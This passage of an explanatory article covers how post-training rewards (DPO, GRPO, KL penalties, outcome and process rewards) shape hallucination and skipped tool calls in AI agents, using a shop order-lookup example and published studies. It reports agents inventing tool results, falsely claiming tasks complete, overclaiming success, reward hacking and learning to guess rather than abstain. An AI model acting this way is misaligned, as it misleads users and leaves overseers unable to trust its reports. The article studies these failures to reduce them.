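# Training objectives against hallucination and skipped tool use in AI agents

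## How agents use tools and how rewards train them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps and can call tools, such as a search engine, a database query or a code interpreter. Like any language model, an agent may hallucinate, which means stating as fact something that is false or that its evidence does not support. For example, it may invent the result of a search it never ran. An agent may also skip a tool call that the task requires and answer without it. Developers try to train these failures out by changing which behaviour earns a reward. The details of the reward matter a great deal, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the designers did not intend.

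### An order, a lookup and a refund

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer asks what is happening with order 5512. The agent has one tool, the function `get_order_status`, which takes an order number and returns the current record from the shop's database. The model cannot have learned the answer in training, because the customer placed the order last week.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train language models after pretraining, describes the cycle that follows. The developer has already listed the tool's name, purpose and arguments in the model's instructions. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names `get_order_status` and gives 5512 as the argument. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the call by querying the database and adds the result to the context,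 the text from which the model continues. Here the result is "returned to warehouse, 2 October", and the model then writes, "Your parcel came back to our warehouse on 2 October."

A second agent handles refunds. It receives the first agent's answer that the goods are back and pays the customer £60. The two agents form an agentic pipeline, a chain in which later steps rely on earlier outputs. The first agent's trajectory is the full record of its attempt, with its text, its call and the database's reply. The refund agent receives only the final sentence, so it cannot check it against the trajectory.

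Lambert's loop for the harness is a few lines of code. If the model's response contains tool calls, the harness runs them, appends the results and asks the model to continue. If the response contains no call, the harness returns the text as the answer. The loop doesn't test whether the task needed a call. If the model had written the sentence about the warehouse without calling a tool first, the harness would have passed it on, and the refund agent would have paid £60 on a guess. Many production systems enforce the format of calls by restricting the model to valid arguments of the declared type. That check can ensure that the order number has the right form, but not that it belongs to this customer.

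### Training after pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to answer questions and use tools.

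In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes first, developers collect finished examples and adjust the model so that each token in them becomes more probable. For the order desk, one example would be a complete trajectory with a question, a tool call, a result and an answer. Writing trajectories by hand takes time and money, so most current collections are synthetic or start from a model's own attempts. Developers also leave the tool's output out of the calculation, because learning to predict it would give the model practice in composing database records itself.

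Preference training works from pairs. For each prompt there is a chosen response and a rejected one: say, a trajectory that looks up order 5512 and one that answers without looking. The most common method of this type is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises the following loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] )

π is the probability that the current model gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start, π equals π_ref, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Lambert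 thinks preference training on trajectories can improve a model's decisions about when to call a tool and when to answer directly. But DPO usually uses a fixed set of pairs, which may stop resembling what the model produces as training goes on.

Reinforcement learning (RL) removes that limitation by scoring the model's own new attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of sampling responses to a prompt, assigning each a numerical reward, and adjusting the model to make higher-reward responses more likely. For an agent, each sample is a whole trajectory, which often receives a single reward at the end.

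Some evidence suggests that fresh attempts matter. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two versions of a simpler method, which fine-tuned a small mathematical model only on its correct solutions. One version drew solutions from the initial model, and the other drew them from the model as it changed during training. They performed alike early on, but the version with fresh samples was clearly ahead later. Lambert also reports a study by Chu and colleagues in which models followed directions through city streets. Training used compass directions, and the test switched to left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the switched test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Neither experiment concerned honesty about tool results, so they support reinforcement learning as a general method but provide little evidence about any particular reward.

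Developers usually combine the methods. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples for fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and roughly ten thousand prompts for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has since taken a much larger share of the computing. According to Lambert, by 2026 several developers were training specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merging their skills into one model.

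In most cases, fine-tuning still has to come before reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already produces sometimes. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a specific film quotation, with a reward of 1 for the quotation and 0 for anything else, minus a penalty for length. An 8-billion-parameter model that never produced the quotation before reinforcement learning still never produced it afterwards. When fine-tuning first raised the rate to 42.8%, reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%. The same limit applies to tool use: if the order agent makes the lookup in only one attempt in 200, about 98% of groups of four attempts will contain no lookup to reward.

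### What earns the score, and who gives it

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or the final state of the system. The order agent would receive 1 if its answer matched the database and 0 if it did not, however it arrived at the answer. A process reward depends on the steps taken. It might reward the agent for calling `get_order_status` with the right number, even if the agent then misreported the result.

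Outcome rewards are simple to compute and leave the model free to find its own route. However, they reward a lucky guess as much as a lookup and give no partial credit on hard tasks. Clay and colleagues measured the effect of partial credit on a single competition mathematics problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved it in 3.9% of samples. Training with a reward for the correct final answer alone raised the rate to 10.2%, while training that also rewarded intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. This was a favourable case, since the researchers could work out in advance which five intermediate results deserved credit. In their quotation experiment, a reward for coming close to the target helped a weak model, but a model that could already produce the quotation did worse with it than with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because near misses received too much credit.

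Developers generally write a program to assign these scores when a program can do so. It can compare the reported status with the database, or search the trajectory for a call with the right order number. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, scores its trajectories with a rule-based check of this kind. Such programs take little compute and score consistently, but they measure only what someone has written as a rule. No simple rule can determine whether a message to a customer explains a delay clearly, or whether it implies a check that nobody made.

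For such questions, developers use a model as the grader. Some use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to output a single score, and others use a general language model instructed to judge. Lambert describes a growing practice of giving the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. One published template has 7 to 20 weighted items, with negative weights for common mistakes. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. They also introduce the grader's errors, and training will reinforce answers that score highly by mistake as readily as answers that deserve their scores.

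### The arithmetic of GRPO

A raw score does not say how the model should change. A reward of 1 means little on a task that the model always completes and a great deal on one that it nearly always fails. Algorithms therefore convert each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than expected. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate what to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dispenses with that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

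advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the order agent makes four attempts at the same question. In one it looks up the order and reports the status correctly, for a reward of 1. In the other three it gives a wrong status, for a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, gives +1.5 and −0.5.) The update makes the tokens in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable.

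| Rewards of the four attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all four attempts score the same, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does in its account of GRPO. The group then provides no learning signal, whether the attempts were all good or all bad. Many developers therefore test prompts before training and keep only those the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

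*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third level of reward for responses that admit ignorance. If the reward distinguished only correct from not correct, admitting ignorance and inventing an answer would score the same, and training would not favor either.

The formula also gives the same advantages if every reward is increased by a constant or multiplied by the same positive number. So if the only two scores are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, lowering the score for a wrong answer to −1 doesn't change the advantages. The penalty only matters when a third score is possible.

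Dividing by the standard deviation is open to dispute because it gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all attempts have the same result. A lone success among four attempts gets +1.73, but a lone success among 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, gets about +7.9. Lambert cites a proposal by Liu and colleagues to drop the division and use only the distance from the mean. He adds that this has a drawback, because the model may have the most to learn from a rare success on a hard prompt.

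With an outcome reward, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the trajectory. *FIPO* (2026) criticizes this for crediting each step equally, whatever it contributed to the result. If the agent looked up the wrong order first, then the right one, and answered correctly, training would reinforce both lookups.

*DeepSeekMath* also gives a process version, which scores each step and normalises the scores across the whole group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If two attempts both report the correct status, one after a lookup and one by luck, an outcome reward scores them equally and neither changes the model. Suppose the process version scores two steps in each, giving 1 and 1 to the attempt with the lookup and 0 and 1 to the lucky one. The lookup tokens then get an advantage of about +1.15, and the tokens in the step where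 the lucky attempt skipped the lookup get about −1.15. The tokens in both final answers get about +0.58.

### Holding the model near its starting point

Reinforcement learning strongly optimizes whatever the grader measures. Lambert writes that with learned reward models, the training score usually keeps rising while the quality that people care about improves for a time and then declines. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

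The standard restraint is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

The reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. In practice, software estimates the divergence by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to each token the current model samples. If the current model samples a token with probability 0.4 and the reference gave it 0.1, that token contributes log 4, about 1.39, in the simplest estimate. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04, which would make the penalty about 0.055. The penalty grows large where the current model favours text to which the reference assigned a very low probability. According to Clay and colleagues, the penalty is there to limit reward hacking and keep the model's language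 fluent. DPO builds the same restraint into its loss through the frozen copy and β.

Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty because it limits how far the model can explore over long training runs, and because their rewards had become harder to over-optimise. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* also leaves it out. The argument for removing it is reasonable when a program compares a number with the known answer. It is weaker when a model grades whether an agent has reported its work honestly, because such a grader can be fooled and the penalty is one of the safeguards against that.

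## What counts as fabrication and what counts as skipping a tool

To penalise dishonest tool use, developers must define it precisely enough for a program or a grading model to recognise it. An agent that never looks up an order may send the customer the same wrong sentence as one that looks it up and misreports the record, but a checker needs different evidence to detect each failure.

### Five failures at the order desk

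The database record for order 5512 reads "returned to warehouse, 2 October". The agent that answers the customer can fail in at least five ways.

| Failure | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| False fact from memory | "You can return goods within 60 days", when the shop allows 30 | A reference answer |
| Hallucinated tool call | A call to `track_parcel`, which does not exist, or a lookup of an invented order number | The tool registry; for the order number, also the conversation or the database |
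| Skipped call | "Your parcel should arrive tomorrow", with no lookup | The call log, and a prior decision that the task requires a lookup |
| Invented tool result | "Our system shows that the parcel left the depot today", when no tool returned that | The call log and the returned data |
| False report of work | "I have asked the courier to redeliver", with no such request | The call log; for claims of success, also the final state of the system |

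The tool registry lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments each one accepts. The call log is the harness's record of the calls it ran.

Invented results and false reports of work count as fabrication, because both misdescribe what happened in the trajectory. Skipping a tool is a fault in the agent's actions, regardless of what it then tells the customer. An agent can skip a tool without fabricating, for instance by writing, "Parcels usually arrive within five days, but I have not looked yours up." If it writes "Our system shows" without a lookup, it has done both. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, makes similar distinctions, with separate labels for invented parameter values, claimed actions that do not appear in the record, and false claims that a task succeeded.

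A registry check takes little compute and is exact, but it covers only some of the errors a call can contain. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) built one that rejects a call if the tool does not exist, if an argument is undeclared or missing, or if a value has the wrong type. By construction, it catches every such error. Iyer also scripted 400 calls that named one tool but carried arguments meant for another. In 61 of them, the arguments happened to fit the named tool, so the check accepted the call.

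The registry also determines what counts as an error, since the same output can be correct with one list of tools and a hallucination with another. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a small Llama model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool for 22.8% of queries when the tools had their original names. The rate rose to 50.4% when the researchers substituted an equivalent tool with a different name.

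False reports of work can be harder to detect, because every step in the log may be genuine. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) attributes 235 of the claims it classifies (69.3%) to overstated success. In one case, a programming agent had to keep the indexes on database tables the same whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. It ran two tests, which both passed, and reported that all tasks were complete. But for tables whose keys already had a certain form, its code stopped before restoring the indexes, and the tests did not cover that case. A checker that only confirmed that the tests had run and passed would have accepted the report.

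Developers have begun to measure this failure in their own models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the system cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models, which describe how the company tested them, include scores for false claims of having completed a task. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding work.

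### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a customer asks for the current status of a parcel, and the agent skips the lookup and correctly guesses that the parcel is back at the warehouse. A checker that has only a reference answer will pass the answer. The agent has still skipped a required call, because it had no other way of knowing the status. If it adds "according to our records", that claim is also a fabrication, because the agent read no record.

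*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 tasks designed to expose such guesses. In each, a simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would probably remember, so answering from memory gives the wrong answer. The 19 models in the main comparison failed to make a valid call on 11.8% to 28.5% of these tasks.

All such figures depend on correctly identifying which calls a task requires, which is easy to get wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) audited 945 tasks with simulated tools. In 360 of them, the stored list of correct calls contradicted the request the agent received, for example by naming a different product. A reward based on those lists would have penalised agents for doing what the user asked.

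An agent may also make the lookup, receive "returned to warehouse", and tell the customer that the parcel is out for delivery. The error is visible only when the answer is compared with the returned data, because the call log looks normal. This belongs with invented results, because the agent presents a status that the tool did not return as the result of its lookup. Soni has a separate label for responses that ignore the result. It applied to at most 5.5% of the tool tasks for 17 of the 19 models, but to 30.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The label also covers answers that omit the returned value, which may be unhelpful without being false.

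Soni uses "output fabrication" only for details that a model adds after a real call, and reports low rates of it, from 0.1% to 2.4%. Those rates leave out a common form of fabrication, in which a model invents a result without calling the tool. Two models that Soni excluded from the main comparison made no clean calls on the tasks that required one, but in several cases they still wrote "Per", followed by a tool's name and plausible values. Soni counts these responses as skipped calls. Under the definitions used here they are also invented results, so a low fabrication rate in one benchmark may be compatible with a high rate in another.

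A hallucinated call can produce an answer that matches the returned data. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. When a user asked about defects at the bonding station, the agent queried the database for "BOND-1", but the station's real identifier was S4. The query returned zero rows. The agent read this as "no failures recorded" and reported that quality at the station was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

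A checker that compared the summary with the returned data would have found them consistent. It would have needed the list of valid stations, or some other way to recognise that "BOND-1" did not match the station in the question, to detect the error. The equivalent at the order desk would be an agent that looks up order 5521 by mistake, finds nothing, and tells the customer that the shop has no such order.

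Chethan then put 72 routine questions to one model, Qwen3-32B, using tools with free-text parameters. The model invented the identifier in 31 of them (43%). The paper is inconsistent about the results of those calls. The text says 27 of the 31 returned nothing, while the results table lists 27 empty results as a separate group with valid queries. When the tools accepted only identifiers from a fixed list, the model invented none. Chethan, who works for Siemens, was testing a more elaborate system that also attached information about each station, but concedes that a plain list of permitted values would probably have removed most of the errors. The 43% rate comes from a single model in a simulated plant.

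A fixed list does not help when an identifier is valid but wrong. After an agent had written its first tool call, Gurram changed one argument to another valid value, such as from London to Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. The agents rarely recovered by noticing that the result was about the wrong thing and repeating the call correctly.

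Finally, some tasks need no tool. If a customer asks what "returned to warehouse" means, an agent that answers directly has not skipped a tool. Soni included 250 such questions, with the same tools available, and counted any call as a failure. Qwen2.5-72B made no unnecessary calls, whereas Llama-3.1-70B, a model of similar size, made them on 77.7% of the questions. On the tasks that did require a tool, Llama's tendency to make calls looks like appropriate tool use. A reward that only counted calls would reinforce this tendency, and would also encourage superficial searches that a model runs only to earn the reward.

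### Hallucinated calls in coding agents

The largest count of hallucinated calls comes from software engineering. Shan, Huo and colleagues (*StateMirror*, 2026) started from a public collection of 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a system in which a language model edits and tests code. They kept at most one failed and one successful run for each programming issue, which left 4,398 runs with 120,801 calls. They confirmed that 9,595 of these calls, about 8%, were hallucinated.

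Their definition is broader than the registry check. A call is hallucinated if it relies on a false assumption about the current state of the workspace, such as that a certain file exists or that a code module contains a certain function. Wrong assumptions about files and directories made up 43.3% of the cases, those about Python packages and their contents 41.9%, and those about the harness and the format of its tools 14.7%. For example, one agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file with a command that took no line numbers, so the harness would have treated "100" as a file name.

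The errors appeared in 46.6% of the failed trajectories and 32.3% of the successful ones. The researchers measured recovery in 1,606 episodes that began with a command naming an identifiable file, module or function. When the agent eventually ran the intended command correctly, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens to do so. In 30.3% of the episodes, the agent never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 more steps and eventually failed the task. The wrong assumption may not have caused all of these failures, since harder tasks could produce both more wrong assumptions and more failures.

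Unlike "BOND-1", most of these errors produced an error message from the environment, so the agent had a chance to correct itself. The formal definition also makes no exception for exploration. An agent that is unsure where a file is might try the most likely path and read the error, as a programmer would, but under this definition it has made a hallucinated call. Penalizing every such call in training could discourage a quick way of finding things out.

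Shan and colleagues also built a program that checks a call against the workspace before it runs. On 2,508 calls labelled by experts, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it caught 72% of the hallucinated calls. Each check typically took about 1.5 milliseconds. The best of three language models that judged the same calls was correct in 69% of its warnings and caught 53% of the hallucinated calls. For this type of failure, a program with access to the workspace can give developers a better signal than a model that reads a description of it.

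### How a parser produced fabricated results

The other part of Gurram's study measured how often agents report a tool's result when no tool has run. Thirteen models worked on tasks with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. Most attempted 200 tasks, and three attempted 50. Gurram counted a trajectory as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but its answer asserted a result or action that could only have come from a tool. Empty answers, refusals and statements of intent did not count.

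The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are probably too low, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases flagged by a language model acting as judge. When the rule did flag a trajectory, the judge almost always flagged it too. The judge's figure for Gemini-2.0-Flash was 65.5%. Gurram had not yet compared either method with human labels.

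Models that more often finished without a tool call also fabricated more often, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of fabrication, which only counts trajectories without tool output. To see why the calls were missing, Gurram examined the 469 trajectories without a call from the nine proprietary models. In 462 of them, the model had written a request for a tool and then written its final answer in the same completion, before any result could arrive.

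The harness's parser, the code that reads the model's output, looked first for a final answer. When it found one, it ended the episode and discarded the request. The harness also set no stop sequence, a marker that would have halted the model's output after the request. In the loop that Lambert describes, the harness would have run the call and let the model answer again. In Gurram's loop, the customer would have received whatever status the model predicted the database would return.

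The same model can behave very differently with another interface. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of trajectories with this harness, and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model sends its request in a dedicated format instead of ordinary text. In Iyer's tests, which used prompts designed to provoke errors, ten models named nonexistent tools 34 times when they wrote their calls as free text, but only 3 times when the interface enforced the declared format.

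The models still contributed to the failure. By the judge's count, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated in 28 of its 30 trajectories without a call, while GPT-4o-mini did so in only 29 of 120. Gurram calls fabrication in these runs a joint product of model and harness, which seems right. The evidence is limited, though, because the thirteen models are now old, a single researcher ran the study, and the detailed logs of the open-weight models have not survived. Gurram could therefore trace the proprietary models' missing calls to the parser, but not the highest rate, which was that of Hermes-3.

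### What a misdirected penalty teaches

Suppose a developer trains the order agent in Gurram's harness to discourage fabrication, with a reward of 1 for a correct status backed by a lookup that ran, 0 for declining to answer, and −1 for stating a status without such a lookup. In three of four attempts, the model writes a correct call to `get_order_status` and then a guessed answer, and the harness discards the call. In the other, the model replies that it cannot help.

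The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0. GRPO therefore gives the refusal an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone success among four attempts would get, and gives each of the others −0.58. The update makes giving up more probable. Because an outcome reward applies to every token, it also makes the correct tool calls in the other attempts less probable, along with the guesses.

The outcome improves if one attempt stops after the request and waits for the result. With rewards of 1, −1, −1 and 0, that attempt has an advantage of +1.51, each discarded call −0.90, and the refusal +0.30, so training would favour waiting. But some models would rarely produce such an attempt. In the study's ordinary runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of the tasks that Gurram could verify. At that rate, if four attempts at a task were independent, about 78% of groups would contain no executed call.

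Penalties for bad formatting carry a similar risk. *Agent-as-Tool* (2025) gave a properly formatted answer a reward from 0 to 1, depending on its overlap with the reference, and gave anything malformed −2. If the parser misread a correct answer as malformed, that answer would score worse than any well-formatted wrong one. Small formatting differences can cause this. Iyer's strict check rejected 21 calls because the model had put a number in quotation marks, though a more lenient harness would have converted the quoted value to a number.

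Reinforcement learning can tolerate some faults in the environment. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random during training, and a 3-billion-parameter model learned almost as well when failures were infrequent. When failures were frequent, too few attempts succeeded to provide a reliable reward. Those failures were random and came with an error message. A parser that discards every call written in a particular style gives no error message and penalises the same behaviour each time, so its effect is unlikely to average out over many attempts.

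It therefore makes sense to repair the harness before penalising the model. Gurram suggests native function calling, a stop sequence after each request, or a rule that rejects any final answer following a call that has not run. To find such faults during training, a developer needs to keep the model's raw output as well as the call log, because a discarded request looks the same in the log as one the model never made. Soni excluded one model from the benchmark's results because a formatting fault had garbled its output. A developer can likewise exclude from the update any attempt in which the harness failed to run a valid call.

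## Why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing and invented tool use

Training can teach an agent to guess even when the harness runs every tool call. If only correct answers are rewarded, the order agent earns 0 for admitting that it could not find order 5512. A wrong guess also earns 0, but a guess is sometimes right, so guessing earns more on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) bases a general explanation of hallucination on this incentive.

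Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make two claims, which need separate evidence. The first, about pretraining, is that a base model will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The second, about scoring, is that later training fails to remove these falsehoods because the usual tests reward guessing. They moved the second claim into the title of the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in May 2026.

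### Errors that begin in pretraining

A model can learn some facts, such as the spelling of common words, from patterns in its training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a thousand of them does not help the model predict another. If the training text mentions a person's birthday once or never, the model has little or nothing to learn it from, but it has still learned that a date usually follows "was born on".

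Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with classification. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random falsehoods. Any base model can take it by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. If the model cannot separate the two kinds of statement, it will also produce falsehoods when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ

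A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 possible errors, so the middle term is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could fit the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

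For facts without a pattern, the bound depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the data grows. The correction is about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples, which leaves a bound of about 18%, and about 12 points with one million, which leaves about 8%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, reached a similar result but did not account for prompts or "I don't know" responses.

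Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that this account understates how hard hallucination is to cure. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only continues patterns of text and cannot detect when it lacks a fact. In their view, changing the reward cannot remove hallucination, and only an external system that checks claims can. Kalai and colleagues answer such arguments by pointing out that their bound applies to calibrated base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. This shows that errors are avoidable in principle, but not that a general model can learn when to decline.

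The order agent is worse off than a model asked for a birthday, because the status of order 5512 cannot be in its training data. A lookup can supply the status, but Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not fully solve the problem, because a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing if its score does not depend on honesty.

### How scoring preserves the guesses

Their argument about scoring has five steps.

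1. A grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
2. The model is unsure, but some answer it could give has a probability p of being correct, where p is above zero.
3. Answering scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better, however small p is.
4. Developers select and train models to do well on tests with this kind of grading.
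5. Post-training therefore favours models that guess.

The first three steps are simple arithmetic (for a birthday, p is about 1/365), and Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. They support the fourth step with a review of ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

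This review describes what the tests reward but does not measure how much the tests change the models. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as entirely theoretical. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the analysis names two causes but does not separate them by experiment. The model may be unable to retrieve a fact, or it may have learned that abstaining earns no reward.

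The pressure to sound certain could also come from human feedback. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who compare responses often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and reward models trained on their choices learn to score confident answers higher. If so, better benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive.

When developers train an agent with reinforcement learning, the argument applies without benchmarks, because the right-or-wrong grade is itself the training reward. Suppose that in four attempts the order agent guesses correctly once, guesses wrongly twice and admits once that it doesn't know. GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other attempts −0.58. The update therefore makes both the wrong guesses and the admission less likely.

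Rewarding only correct answers rarely reinforces guessing on questions the model has almost no chance of getting right. If the model guesses a birthday four times, at odds of 1 in 365 per guess, only about 1% of these groups of four will contain a correct guess, and the rest leave the model unchanged. Most of the pressure to guess comes from questions with reasonable odds, which many developers also keep for training. On these questions, answering usually earns more reward on average than abstaining, so the model may learn to stop abstaining altogether.

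### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of short factual questions, with responses graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for models without web access. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined about 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

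Subtracting a penalty for each error changes the ranking. The two models score the same when

0.24 − 0.75 × penalty = 0.22 − 0.26 × penalty

which gives a penalty of 0.02 / 0.49, or about 0.04. With any larger penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini comes out ahead. Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the true crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.02 to about 0.06, which is still very small.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with penalty 0.2 | Score with penalty 1 |
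|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| o3 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | −0.08 |
| o4-mini | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.09 | −0.51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.04 |

With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini also overtakes GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o answers twice as many questions correctly. A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat three of the five models. Developers therefore have to choose the penalty carefully, because each value implies a confidence level below which a model should decline to answer.

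The figures are also evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov. A model with no usable sign of its own ignorance would decline questions more or less at random. If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, its share of correct answers would have fallen from 24% to about 12%. The newer model declined 52% and still answered 22% correctly, so it appears to have declined mainly questions it would have gotten wrong.

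The comparison cannot show that a change in reward caused the improvement. OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5 models to hallucinate less when they rely on their own knowledge, but it does not publish the rewards or compare two versions that differ only in their rewards. The models compared may also differ in size, data and many other ways.

### Refusals lost in mathematics training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) avoided that difficulty in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by testing the same models before and after reinforcement learning. They trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Because the original problems all came with solutions, "I don't know" never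 received a reward.

The researchers then gave the models problems that have no answer, for example because the text omits an essential number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in a set written by people before training and 8% after. Refusals fell in all four models.

In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the same test problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school-level word problems and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems, but stayed at 72% on another standard set. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to decline until unanswerable problems made up about 30% of its training problems.

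Refusals disappear when nothing in the training rewards them. Reinforcement learning itself does not seem to be the cause, since both versions used the same algorithm. Song and colleagues go further and say that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. As evidence, they report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions after extra training only in mathematics. However, all of their answerable test questions were mathematical, so they cannot rule out that the model began to decline factual questions it could have answered.

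### Invented tools after training to reason

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) interprets the results of a study by Yin and colleagues as the same failure in tool use. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, is built from 296 tools and has two tests in which an agent should admit that it cannot do the task. In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the user describes a task that needs a particular tool, but the model has only an irrelevant one. In one no-tool case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the missing tool to find a restaurant's address and gave one on "Delicious St, Foodville".

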